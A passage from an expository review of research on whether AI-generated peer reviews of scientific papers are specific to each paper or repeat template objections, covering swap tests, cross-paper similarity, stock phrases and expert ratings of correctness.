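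But that agreement might have come from stock complaints. If GPT-4 asked for more experiments in every review, and human reviewers often did the same, the two would agree even if GPT-4 had understood nothing about the paper. Liang and colleagues therefore compared the GPT-4 review of one paper with the human reviews of another. For a journal paper, they picked the other paper at random from the same journal and the same broad category, such as biological sciences or physical sciences. If the first paper belonged to several categories, the other had to belong to the same ones. For an ICLR paper, they picked any other paper from that year's conference.

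Swapping GPT-4's reviews between papers cut their overlap with human reviews from 30.85% to 0.43% for the journals and from 39.23% to 3.91% for ICLR. About 1% of the original overlap remained for the journals and 10% for ICLR. The swap would have made no difference on average if GPT-4 had written the same review for every paper. The journal result was similar when a match with any of a paper's human reviewers counted, with a fall from 57.55% to 1.13%.

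Matching errors are far too small to explain drops of this size. The result refutes the strongest version of the complaint, that AI reviews are mostly interchangeable. It also shows that GPT-4's agreement with human reviewers depended mostly on the particular paper.

In the same study, GPT-4 was more likely to raise a problem that several human reviewers had noticed. For the journal papers, it raised 11.39% of the criticisms made by only one reviewer, 20.67% of those made by two, and 31.67% of those made by three or more. The reason is more likely that some flaws are easy for both GPT-4 and people to see than that everyone makes the same stock complaints. If the shared criticisms were stock complaints, more of the overlap should have remained when reviews were swapped between papers.

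The overlap was also higher for weaker papers. At ICLR it was 30.63% for papers chosen for talks and 47.09% for rejected ones. The overlap between two human reviewers also rose, from 23.54% to 43.80%. (The abstract gives 43.80% as GPT-4's figure for rejected papers, apparently by mistake.) Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws. This is plausible, but reviewers who want to reject a paper may also list more criticisms, which gives each of GPT-4's criticisms a better chance of matching one.

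### How many templates could the test miss?

The swap test shows that whole reviews are not interchangeable, but they can still contain many template objections. The result is therefore compatible with the experience of some of the researchers who tried the system on their own papers and found its comments too vague.

A template objection adds to the overlap after a swap only if a human reviewer of the other paper happens to make the same objection and the matcher accepts the pair. Let t be the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that are templates, and q the average chance that a template finds a match in a human review of an unrelated paper. If specific criticisms almost never match after a swap, then

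overlap after the swap ≈ t × q.

For ICLR, the overlap after the swap was 3.91%. This means about 8% of GPT-4's criticisms were templates if q is 50%, or 39% if q is 10%. Liang and colleagues did not measure q, so their result is compatible with both.

Human reviewers may rarely make the stock objections that an AI reviewer favours, in which case swapping reviews between papers would not reveal how many of its criticisms are templates. Suppose an AI reviewer writes ten criticisms of every paper. Three are specific, and a human reviewer of the same paper raises them too. The other seven are requests that the AI reviewer makes every time and humans almost never make. The overlap is 30% before the swap and close to zero afterwards, just as in the journals, although 70% of the criticisms are templates. GPT-4 did have habits that human reviewers did not share. In a sample of 500 ICLR papers, it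 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as they did.

The matcher may also reject a template because of the nouns in it. One GPT-4 comment that Liang and colleagues reproduce asks for more on "the potential real-world implications of membership leakage in PLMs". PLMs are pretrained language models, and membership leakage means that an outsider can work out whether a particular text was in the training data. Without those nouns, the comment just asks for the implications of the work, which would fit almost any paper. If the swap paired it with a human review that asks for the implications of a new image classification method, the underlying request would be the same. But the pair would probably not count, because GPT-4 was instructed to ignore superficial similarities and the researchers discarded anything below a 7. Another comment, "The authors should provide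 more details about the experimental setup to ensure reproducibility", has no such nouns and would be more likely to match after a swap.

A more lenient matcher would introduce another problem. If it counted any two requests for another comparison as the same, a stock request for "more baselines" would still match after the swap, but so would a well-informed request to include a particular method that the authors had overlooked. Running the test at several levels of strictness would be more useful, because it would show how quickly the overlap remaining after the swap grows as the matching becomes more lenient. Liang and colleagues report that overlap only for matches rated 7 or above.

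The choice of the other paper also matters. The category "biological sciences" covers everything from protein structures to bird migration, and a complaint that would suit nearly every paper on protein structures could still fail to match anything in a review of a paper on birds. ICLR papers have more in common, which may be why about nine times as much overlap remained after the swap there, in absolute terms. But ICLR is also broad, and a swap between two papers on the same kind of model would probably leave more overlap. Some of the extra overlap would come from specific criticisms, since two papers on the same subject can have the same flaw.

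Liang and colleagues swapped only the GPT-4 reviews, not the human ones, so we can't tell whether 3.91% is high or low for an ICLR reviewer. The closest thing to a human baseline is the 0.4% that Gusev found for reviews of different papers, but that sample includes recent reviews that models wrote or edited.

### Criticisms that no human made

The swap test is least informative about AI criticisms that had no human match before the swap, because they add nothing to the original overlap and so can't make it fall. When GPT-4 was compared with a single human reviewer, 69% of its criticisms of journal papers and 61% of its criticisms of ICLR papers had no match. These shares dropped to 42% and 23% when it was compared with all of a paper's human reviewers together.

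The difference between these figures is a reason not to treat unmatched criticisms as generic or wrong. Many criticisms that one reviewer did not make were in another reviewer's report. Human criticisms often go unmatched too. An unmatched AI criticism may point to a real flaw that everyone else missed, or it may be a misreading of the paper or a template objection.

The swap gives a little evidence about GPT-4's unmatched criticisms. If many of them had been stock complaints that human reviewers also use often, some would have matched reviews of other papers, but very few did. The unmatched criticisms are therefore mostly either specific or templates that the test is bad at detecting, such as those that humans seldom use and those that include the paper's own nouns.

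Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's reviews only with human reviews. Finding template objections that humans seldom use would require comparing GPT-4's reviews of different papers with each other.

### Later models

No swap test of this kind seems to have been published for reviews generated by models from 2025 or 2026. In 2023, GPT-4 received only part of many papers and had no access to figures, code or the web, so the 2023 percentages should not be applied to current AI reviewers.

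The limited evidence on newer models mostly concerns overlap between AI and human reviews of the same paper. In Kim and colleagues' study of three agents from late 2025, 74.0% of the AI criticisms matched a point in at least one human review, compared with 57.55% for GPT-4 in the journal sample. The increase may not reflect better reviewing, because the two studies used different matching methods and the agents could list only their five most important points. Even if agreement with humans has improved, the remaining 26% of criticisms could still include template objections.

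*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) gives some reason to expect repetition that a strict matcher would miss. It compares reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, and groups the weaknesses by theme into 14 clusters. Weak comparison with baselines was particularly common in the AI reviews, while human reviewers more often objected to a lack of analysis of computing costs. Two complaints about baselines would usually fail to match in a swap test because they name different methods and datasets. But a shared theme is weak evidence of a template, since many of the papers may really have had weak baselines, and each complaint may have named the missing comparison.

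## The same objections repeated across different papers

Comparing an AI reviewer's reviews of many papers can expose template objections that the swap test misses. Researchers have compared whole reviews, exact phrases, stock objections and the broad subjects that reviewers criticise.

### Similarity between whole reviews

Baumann and colleagues measure cross-paper similarity (InterSim) by averaging over pairs of reviews of different papers. The similarity of two reviews with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

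sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a controlled test, Baumann and colleagues picked 60 ICLR 2026 submissions at random, had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review each one, and compared the results with the papers' real reviews. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's.

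Even the human figure is far from 0, because all ICLR reviews share a form and the vocabulary of machine learning. For comparison, human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.811. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers fall about halfway between the two human figures, and Claude's fall about a quarter of the way up from the lower one.

The human baseline is not quite fair, though. Each AI figure compares reviews by the same model, while the human figure compares reviews by different people. One person who reviewed 60 papers would probably repeat some complaints and phrases too. Comparing several reviews by the same person would give a better baseline, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

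Both models also used a single prompt for every paper. It listed seven things to consider, from technical quality to citations, and required five sections in each review. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that using different prompts might have produced more varied reviews.

In the 75,800 real reviews of ICLR 2026 papers, the gap was much smaller. Reviews that Pangram labelled as fully AI-generated had an average cross-paper similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. If both sets of similarities are roughly bell-shaped, a random pair of AI reviews is more alike than a random pair of the others about 58% of the time. The gap exists in all 21 of the conference's subject areas, but it is close to zero in some, such as causal reasoning.

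Review length explains part of this gap. The AI-generated reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424. When Baumann and colleagues kept only reviews of 261 to 672 words, the gap shrank by about half, to 0.480 versus 0.471.

Several things could explain why the real reviews differ less than the simulated ones. Reviewers use different models and prompts, and some edit the output. The comparison group also contains reviews that people wrote with AI help, which may bring it closer to the AI group. A conference that runs every paper through one system, as AAAI-26 did for its official AI reviews, would probably see results closer to those of the controlled test.

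Some of the similarity may come from style, such as repetitive compliments, rather than content. When Fichtl and colleagues had Llama 4 Scout review 50 ICLR papers, 47 of its reviews contained a phrase such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

To reduce this problem, Baumann and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the weaknesses and questions. GPT-5.1's cross-paper similarity was then 33% above the human figure, down from 37% for full reviews, while Claude's rose from 18% to 23% above. In the real reviews, the gap grew from 0.019 to 0.024. Summaries and praise therefore can't explain the whole effect. The wording of the objections might still explain it, since two criticisms with different content can use many of the same words.

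Gusev found that reviews of different papers shared at most 1.0% of their criticisms, whichever of four models did the matching. Even with the strict matching rule, this suggests that reviews can be alike in wording, structure and type of request while rarely naming the same problem in the same part of a paper.

### Repeated phrases

Baumann and colleagues also searched for exact phrases that recurred across papers. The table shows the most common phrase in each group of reviews.

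| Reviews | Most common phrase | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60 papers) | "how does the method handle" | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (60 papers) | "if not, can you comment on" | 13.3% |
| Real ICLR reviews with an AI-generated label (sample of 2,000) | "this paper addresses the problem of" | 0.8% |
| Other real ICLR reviews (sample of 2,000) | "advances in neural information processing systems" | 0.5% |

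The large gap between 21.7% and 0.5% is again between one writer and many. The real AI-generated reviews presumably came from many models and prompts, and their most common phrase was only slightly more common than that of the other reviews. The phrase at the bottom of the table is the title of the NeurIPS proceedings, which reviewers type out when they cite a paper, rather than a criticism.

Reviews can repeat a phrase without repeating an objection. A question that begins "How does the method handle" could end with "noisy data", which would suit hundreds of papers, or with a kind of failure that only the method under review could have. One of each model's five most common phrases is praise ("honest discussion of limitations and" for GPT-5.1 and "comprehensive experimental evaluation across multiple" for Claude). The best candidates for template objections are GPT-5.1's "limited analysis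 of failure modes and", which appeared in 10.0% of its reviews, and Claude's "how sensitive is the method to the choice of", which appeared in 13.3%.

Baumann and colleagues also had both models review their own manuscript, and printed the results. GPT-5.1's review included a question about how sensitive the findings were to the choice of prompt and sampling settings. This closely resembles Claude's stock question about sensitivity, and it would fit almost any study of language models. It is also a good question here because the study used only one reviewing prompt.

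In its review of the manuscript, Claude objected to the small number of models, the single prompt, the third-party labels for AI-generated reviews and the use of embeddings, all of which the manuscript had already listed as limitations. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, who found that language models were 4.5 times as likely as humans to repeat limitations that the authors had disclosed. Because limitations differ from paper to paper, objections copied from them would look specific, and counting phrases or comparing an AI reviewer's reviews across papers would not reveal the copying.

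### Stock objections

Fichtl and colleagues had three models review the same 50 ICLR papers and searched the weaknesses and suggestions for phrasings that would fit almost any machine-learning paper. Their list included requests for more detailed or comprehensive analysis, comparison with more recent work, and real-world datasets, as well as mentions of hyperparameter sensitivity and computational cost.

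Fichtl and colleagues found each of these phrasings in 9 to 37 of Llama 4 Scout's 50 reviews, 2 to 24 of Qwen3's, and 0 to 8 of GPT-5's. None appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews (7%).

These counts don't adjust for review length, and a longer review is more likely to contain any given phrase. GPT-5's reviews were more than seven times as long as human ones and raised a median of 36 points each, compared with 11 for humans.

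Treating all the human reviews of a paper as one long review makes the comparison fairer. Each paper had 3.8 human reviews on average, totaling about 1,740 words, slightly less than one review by Llama. The 14 human reviews that use the most common phrasing come from at most 14 papers.

| Source | Average words per paper | Papers with the most common stock phrasing, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,893 | 37 |
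| Qwen3 | 2,579 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 8 |
| All human reviews of a paper together | about 1,740 | at most 14 |

Llama wrote about as many words as the human reviewers but used its most common phrasing on more than two and a half times as many papers as they could have, so length cannot explain its result. Qwen3's excess is less certain because it wrote about 50% more than the humans. GPT-5 wrote twice as much as all of a paper's human reviewers combined, but used these phrasings about as rarely as they did. Its reviews also score higher than human ones on GranuScore, an automatic measure of how fine-grained a text is, while Llama's and Qwen3's score slightly lower.

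The three models had the same instructions, so the instructions don't explain the differences between them. There is good evidence that Llama 4 Scout writes template objections, but little evidence here that GPT-5 does. GPT-5, the newest of the three, dates from August 2025, so these counts may overstate the problem for the best models of late 2026.

The result for GPT-5 is limited because the list may not cover GPT-5's own stock objections. Fichtl and colleagues discuss the list under the heading of Llama's generic critiques, and they may have drawn it up with Llama's reviews in mind. The phrasings they give don't include, for example, the complaint about failure modes that Baumann and colleagues found in a tenth of GPT-5.1's reviews.

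Searching for phrases also produces false positives and false negatives. A reviewer who points out that a method's computational cost doubles on one dataset makes a specific criticism, but a search for "computational cost" would count it as a stock phrasing. The search would also miss the same template if the model worded it differently. A better test would have people read each objection with the paper's title hidden and judge how many of the other 49 papers it would fit.

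### How much an objection reveals about its paper

Information theory offers a way to put such counts on a common scale. Suppose someone picks one of 50 papers at random and shows you a single objection from its review. You know which papers the reviewer raised that objection about, and have to work out which paper this is. At first there are 50 candidates. If the reviewer raised the objection on k papers, k candidates remain, so the objection has given you

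log₂(50 / k) bits of information.

Each bit halves the number of candidates. Fichtl and colleagues don't calculate bits, but their counts are enough to do so. Llama used its most common stock phrasing on 37 of the 50 papers, so that phrasing gives log₂(50/37), or 0.43 bits, and rules out only 13 candidates. GPT-5's most common stock phrasing, used on 8 papers, gives 2.6 bits. An objection that the reviewer raised on only one paper gives log₂(50), or 5.6 bits, which is enough to identify the paper.

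Each additional template objection adds little information to a review. If Llama had 13 objections like its most common one, each raised independently on 37 of the 50 papers, a review containing all 13 would provide about as much information as one objection unique to its paper. In practice, it would probably provide less, because template objections tend to appear together. A model that asks for more datasets is likely to ask for more baselines too.

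The absence of a template can be more informative than its presence. Llama left its most common phrasing out of 13 of 50 reviews, so an omission carries log₂(50/13), or 1.9 bits, of information. If Llama left the phrasing out because those papers had already done the analysis, it was responding to their content even though the objection itself was generic. We can't tell from the counts whether this was the reason.

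The number of bits also depends on how the objection is worded. "Analyse hyperparameter sensitivity" might apply to 37 papers, but "analyse the sensitivity of" followed by the name of a paper's new algorithm would apply to only one, and would score 5.6 bits because of the name alone. To measure the objection itself, one would first have to remove the paper's own nouns, as in the rough test for specificity described earlier.

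The papers compared should come from a single field, and preferably cover a single topic. If the pool contained 50 machine-learning papers and 50 field studies of birds, and the reviewer never mentioned hyperparameters when reviewing the bird studies, the same objection would give 1.4 bits instead of 0.43. The extra bit would only reflect that the paper was about machine learning.

Finally, the measure doesn't account for whether an objection is correct. A complaint based on a misread equation in one paper would still give the full 5.6 bits.

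### What AI reviewers criticise most and least

Studies of the broader subjects that AI reviewers raise show whether the same kinds of criticism recur. A subject shared between reviews is only weak evidence of a template, but it shows which kinds of template are worth looking for.

Fichtl and colleagues found that 61% of the recommendations in GPT-5's reviews were for a new experiment or analysis, compared with 36% in human reviews. Human reviewers more often recommended clarifying or rewriting something, which made up 56% of their recommendations and 33% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also attached a recommendation to every weakness it listed, while humans did so for 69% of theirs.

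Li and colleagues compared what 12 models and human reviewers criticised in 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They sorted each weakness under one of six headings, such as novelty, clarity and reproducibility, and measured each heading's share of the total. Almost every model criticised clarity less often than people did, by 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 15.0 for GPT-5.4. All 12 models criticised the quality of the writing less often than people did.

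Several models criticised reproducibility more often than human reviewers did, including GPT-4.1-mini (by 13.1 points) and Llama 3.3 70B (by 11.2). Much of the excess came from complaints that the code or data was unavailable. This is a good candidate for a template objection because it takes almost the same form whatever the paper is about. It may also be wrong if the authors uploaded their code separately and the model was given only the paper. Gemini 3 Flash, however, complained about missing code and data exactly as often as human reviewers did, and GPT-5.4-mini only slightly more often.

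The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Li and colleagues told the models to assess each paper under the six headings, including reproducibility, while the human reviewers used the conferences' own forms. But clarity was also a heading, so the instructions don't explain why the models neglected it.

In the same study, human reviews used a more varied vocabulary. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.73 for humans and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models. Length explains at most part of this gap. The ratio usually falls as a text gets longer, and the models wrote more, but Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest ratio even though its reviews were the shortest of any model's, only 39 words longer than the human average. The ratio measures repetition within a review, so it is weak evidence of repetition across papers. The models' most frequent words are more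 relevant, because they overlapped more with each other than with those of human reviewers. Several models favoured words such as "code", "completeness" and "robust".

*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that older models often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it. The study compared eight models with human reviewers on 676 rejected ICLR papers. It took the human criticisms from the area chairs' summaries, filled in details from the individual reviews, and labelled each point by the quality it concerned, such as validity, clarity or novelty. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with humans on weaknesses in novelty was 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 405B.

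Both models scored 0.95 on weaknesses in validity, which sounds impressive but may mean very little. The score is the F1 measure,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the model's labels that the humans also used, and recall is the share of the humans' labels that the model used. Suppose the human reviewers questioned the validity of 90% of the papers. A program that wrote "validity" for every paper without opening it would have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. When nearly every paper gets the same label, agreement on that label is almost automatic.

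Shin and colleagues also noticed that the models listed about the same number of points for every paper, while the number varied considerably among human reviewers. The two Llama models averaged 3.17 strengths and 3.15 weaknesses. The prompt probably contributed, because its answer outline had three bullet points under each heading. A reviewer that always lists three weaknesses must find three even in a paper with only one serious flaw, and stock objections are an easy way to complete the list. Shin and colleagues did not measure how specific the points were, so their data can't show how often this happened.

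*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* covers more recent models' reviews of 100 papers that ICLR 2026 chose for talks, 100 that it accepted as posters and 100 that it rejected, all matched by topic. About half of its 14 themes of weakness would suit almost any machine-learning paper:

- weak comparison with baselines
- limits in the theory
- small-scale experiments
- unreliable benchmarks or metrics
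- poor writing
- too few ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) or too little analysis of hyperparameters
- weak statistics

Other themes are specific to subfields, such as reward design in reinforcement learning or system security against realistic attacks. No number of groups was clearly best statistically, so a different choice would have produced different themes.

People in that study raised computational cost more often than the AI reviewers did, yet it is one of the stock phrasings on Fichtl and colleagues' list. An objection that is a template for one model may be common in human reviews and relatively rare in another model's reviews. Scoring reviews against any fixed list of templates will therefore penalize some AI reviewers more than others.

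AI reviewers may also favor certain parts of a paper. Gusev cites a 2026 study by Ghosh and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers drew more than half of the weaknesses they listed from the appendix. In a sample of real ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses drawn from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. These criticisms may be very specific, because appendices often contain settings and extra results that appear in no other paper.

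## Whether the criticisms point to the paper and are correct

An objection that appears in only one paper's review may still be wrong, and comparing reviews can't reveal that. Someone who knows the field has to check the objection against the paper. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals this way.

### How the scientists rated each criticism

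The papers came from the physical sciences (38), biology (30) and the health sciences (14), and the scientists rated only papers they felt qualified to judge. For each paper, they received reviews from up to three human reviewers and three AI agents, already split into individual criticisms. The agents could also read the code. They had to quote evidence and could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit.

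Each rating had up to three steps. The scientist first decided whether the criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to choose "not correct" if there was even slight doubt. If the criticism passed, the scientist rated its significance as 2 (it would help to improve the paper), 1 (worth keeping, like a note about a typo) or 0 (better left out). If it scored at least 1, the scientist decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has sufficient evidence.

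After rating the criticisms of a paper, the scientist picked the best and the worst of its human reviews. The table compares these with the agents' reviews, averaged over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
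| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The agents were wrong or unclear in 14% to 18% of their criticisms, about twice as often as the best human reviewer. They were correct slightly more often than the worst human, but the difference could be chance. When the agents were right, their criticisms mattered more than those of either human. GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best human, while the other two agents did not differ significantly from the best human. The agents' criticisms were correct about as often when no human had raised them (82%) as when a human had (84%).

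Reviews full of empty objections would not score this well. But the three steps don't test whether a criticism would also fit other papers, so a template objection that was true and important could still count as fully positive.

The limit of five criticisms also helps the agents in this comparison. They were instructed to report only major problems, while the human reviewers also listed typos and small clarifications, which lowered the humans' averages. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, and average by paper so that long reviews don't dominate, but this averaging doesn't remove the effect of selection. In total, the scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 to those by GPT-5.2, so an author could expect about twice as many useful points from the best human. Comparing the agents with each human's five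 most important criticisms would have been fairer.

The results in the evidence column are partly due to the review format, since only the agents had to supply quotations. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, because the rating sheet labelled them.

### How far the raters agreed

A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms, from 27 papers. The two raters agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them and on evidence for 88.0% of those that reached that step, but on significance for only 59.9%. Cohen's kappa is low for all three, at 0.28, 0.12 and 0.31. For correctness and evidence, kappa is low partly because nearly all the answers were "yes".

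Kim and colleagues prefer a coefficient called Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for a yes-or-no question it estimates chance agreement as

2q(1 − q),

where q is the average share of "yes" answers. If both raters say "yes" 90% of the time, AC1 puts chance agreement at 18% and kappa puts it at 82%. AC1 comes to 0.82 for correctness, 0.86 for evidence and 0.44 for significance.

The published counts show how often two scientists agree that a criticism is wrong, which neither coefficient does. Both raters accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms as correct and disagreed about 129, which leaves 36 that both rejected. One rater's judgment that a criticism is incorrect is therefore unreliable. The comparison between AI and human reviewers is more reliable. Both raters rejected 25 of the 340 AI criticisms (7%) and 11 of the 568 human ones (2%).

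### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists could also comment freely. Kim and colleagues found 260 comments that described a definite weakness of the AI reviews and sorted them into 16 categories. The counts show what the scientists chose to mention, which may differ from how often each fault occurred.

The largest category, with 54 comments, is ignorance of a field's norms. It includes the complaint about unpublished parameters at CERN, described earlier. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on farming and biodiversity based global projections on weak models, because the factors of interest explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. The figures were right, but the scientist replied that ecology is hard and that 36% is impressive.

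Several comments in this category describe template objections without using the term. One scientist wrote that a criticism by Claude "applies to virtually all in vitro toxicology studies that inform policy". Another said that an objection by Gemini 3.0 Pro would fit virtually every study that uses CMIP6 climate models to estimate health effects in parts of a country. A third noted that GPT-5.2 had criticised a limitation of the BioSNAP benchmark that affects every method tested on it. The agents had to quote the paper in every criticism, but this evidently did not prevent template objections. Quotations can make them harder to recognise, because only someone who knows the subfield can tell that the same complaint would fit other papers.

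Another 46 comments are about demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope. One paper used maps of gene activity from the brains of healthy donors to help explain brain abnormalities in patients. Claude objected that the disorders might change gene activity. The scientist called this accurate but not constructive, because the authors could not fix it. Kim and colleagues add that no set of patient maps covers all the disorders in question. The same objection would apply to other studies that used the healthy maps for patients.

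In 37 comments, a scientist pointed out that the paper contained something the AI reviewer had called missing, such as the calibration of air-pollution data in China. Gemini made a similar mistake with a paper on a very powerful MRI scanner, saying the imaging methods were missing. The scientist replied that the methods section begins with them, but without a separate subheading. Kim and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the software replacing older parts of an agent's working text with a summary when the text grows too long, which loses details. That may explain some cases, but in this case the scientist thought the missing subheading had confused Gemini.

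Twenty-four comments are about criticisms that were vague, long-winded or lacked a recommendation. Some of these criticisms were still quite specific. For example, Gemini noticed that the farming paper modelled effects across whole landscapes but, in one projection, counted them only within a crop's own area. The scientist complained that the review didn't suggest how to address this.

Nine comments concern evidence that appeared after the paper was written. In one, Claude used a 2024 study to dispute a claim in a 2022 paper about simulating electrons with neural networks. The scientist thought the point was fine but marked it incorrect because the study came out after the paper. Some of the criticisms marked incorrect were therefore unfair rather than false.

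Smaller categories include trivial points (16 comments), limitations the authors had already acknowledged (6), misread figures or captions (6), and inaccurate or invented quotations (5).

The scientists also described strengths, some of which depended on the same attention to detail. One paper presented a wireless health-monitoring patch that reportedly recorded vibrations of up to 400 cycles per second, which requires at least 800 measurements per second. Gemini found that the submitted code paused for half a second between measurements, which allows only about two per second. The scientist commented that the paper's core data were wrong if the authors had used this code, and that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find out. This criticism could not be a template objection, because it depends on a conflict between a number in the paper and a line of its code.

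### Counting references and measuring detail

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic measures of grounding. The simplest ones are computed only from the text of the review.

Fichtl and colleagues counted how often each ICLR review used "Figure", "Table", "Section" or "Equation" followed by a number. They also applied GranuScore, on which a lower number means finer detail. The table shows the total for the four kinds of reference, adjusted for average review length.

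| Source | References per ICLR review | References per 1,000 words | GranuScore, ICLR | GranuScore, *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113.0 | 33 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3 | 28.4 | 11 | 70.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.4 | 0.2 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| Human | 1.3 | 3 | 68.4 | 65.5 |

GPT-5 referred to particular places in the paper far more often than human reviewers did, even after adjusting for length, and its reviews were finer-grained at both venues. Llama almost never did, which fits its heavy use of stock phrases. The human count may be too low, since a keyword search would miss a reviewer who wrote "Fig. 3" or gave a line number.

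The two measures disagree about Qwen3. It referred to the paper almost four times as often per word as humans did, yet its GranuScore was slightly coarser than theirs and almost the same as Llama's for ICLR papers. A review can evidently mention many tables and sections while making fairly general points about them. (The gap between the two open models and the humans is small for ICLR, well within the variation among human reviews.)

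References are also a poor guide to how well a reviewer judges the paper. Fichtl and colleagues compared each model's scores for the ICLR papers with the average human scores. The correlation was 0.62 for GPT-5 but statistically indistinguishable from zero for both Qwen3 (0.13) and Llama (−0.01), although Qwen3's reviews contained about 70 times as many references as Llama's.

### Scoring how well a comment is grounded

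A model trained on human ratings can recognise more kinds of reference than a word search. One such model is RevUtil, which Sadallah and colleagues introduced in 2025 to measure how useful review comments are to authors. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses RevUtil as one of three automatic evaluators and says it is meant to assess, among other things, whether a comment helps authors see what to improve (actionability), where the problem is (grounding) and why the criticism is justified (verifiability). *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) uses a similar measure, "grounding specificity", which covers how explicitly a comment refers to a part of the paper and how clearly it identifies what is wrong there.

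*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses RevUtil's model, a fine-tuned version of the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, to score each point in a review from 1 to 5. The model's agreement with human raters was 0.53 for grounding and 0.51 for actionability. These figures are weighted kappas, which count confusing a 1 with a 5 sixteen times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5. This agreement is good enough to compare large groups of reviews, but not to settle whether a particular comment is well grounded.

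A comment can have a high grounding score and still be false. Claude's criticism of the air-pollution paper was false, but the authors could easily find the part of the manuscript it referred to and would know exactly what they needed to do to address it.

### Linking a criticism to a claim

Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIMCHECK*, search the whole paper for the claims that a criticism disputes. In 60 human reviews of 41 papers rejected by NeurIPS, they marked 168 weaknesses that seemed to challenge a claim. They found at least one specific disputed claim for 120 of these. The other 48 had no clear target, so even human criticisms that seem to dispute a claim often can't be matched to a specific one.

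GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1 were each given a human-written criticism, the paper and a list of the paper's claims, and asked to pick up to three claims that the criticism disputed. On a small set that several people had labelled, every model agreed with the people less than the people agreed with each other. But agreement among the people was also low, with an average F1 of 0.285 when the claims had to match exactly, so the task was hard for both people and models.

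The models also rewrote human criticisms to make them more specific. Two judges compared 20 rewrites by each model with the originals, without knowing which was which. They preferred o3-mini's version 30% of the time and the original 7.5% of the time, but in another 17.5% of cases o3-mini had changed the meaning. They preferred o1's version 22.5% of the time and the original 30% of the time. Some rewrites were more polite but less grounded in the paper. In one, GPT-4o dropped the line number at the start of the human reviewer's comment.

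In the test closest to real reviewing, the models received a paper and one disputed claim from it, and had to find a weakness in the claim themselves. GPT-4o judged that more than 80% of their answers raised a different issue from the human reviewer's. This proves little on its own, because another human might also have raised a different issue, a possibility Ou and colleagues did not test. Stronger evidence comes from their own reading of the answers, many of which they found too generic. One answer complained that a paper lacked "precise evidence" linking a quantity called GSNR to the effect it was supposed to have. The complaint mentions the paper's own quantity but doesn't specify which evidence falls short or why.

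These models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about the AI reviewers of late 2026. *CLAIMCHECK* also leaves out criticisms of omissions, such as missing experiments or related work, because they do not dispute a particular claim. Requests for new experiments and analyses are especially common in AI reviews, so this method would miss many of the objections that most need checking.

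### Specific but peripheral criticisms

A criticism can be specific, grounded and correct but still hardly matter. In Kim and colleagues' study, the scientists rated 34% of the agents' correct criticisms as marginal or not significant, although the prompt had asked only for major problems. They gave the same ratings to 47% of the correct criticisms from the best human reviewers, who had no such instruction.

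Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, suspect that newer models draw too many of their criticisms from the appendix. They had two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) review 800 recent papers from four conferences, each with an appendix of at least 15 pages. The prompt only asked for a review in the style of the conference. For each weakness it listed, the model then named up to two sections of the paper that the weakness came from.

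Averaged over the four models, 62.0% of the weaknesses listed for the ICLR 2027 papers drew on the appendix. In human reviews of ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024, before AI assistance became common, the share was 8.4%. Such heavy use of the appendix seems to be new, since less than 30% of the weaknesses GPT-5 listed involved it. It also doesn't depend much on how the model receives the paper. More than half of the weaknesses GPT-6 Astra listed drew on the appendix whether it read the paper through a coding agent, as plain text, as a PDF or on the ordinary website.

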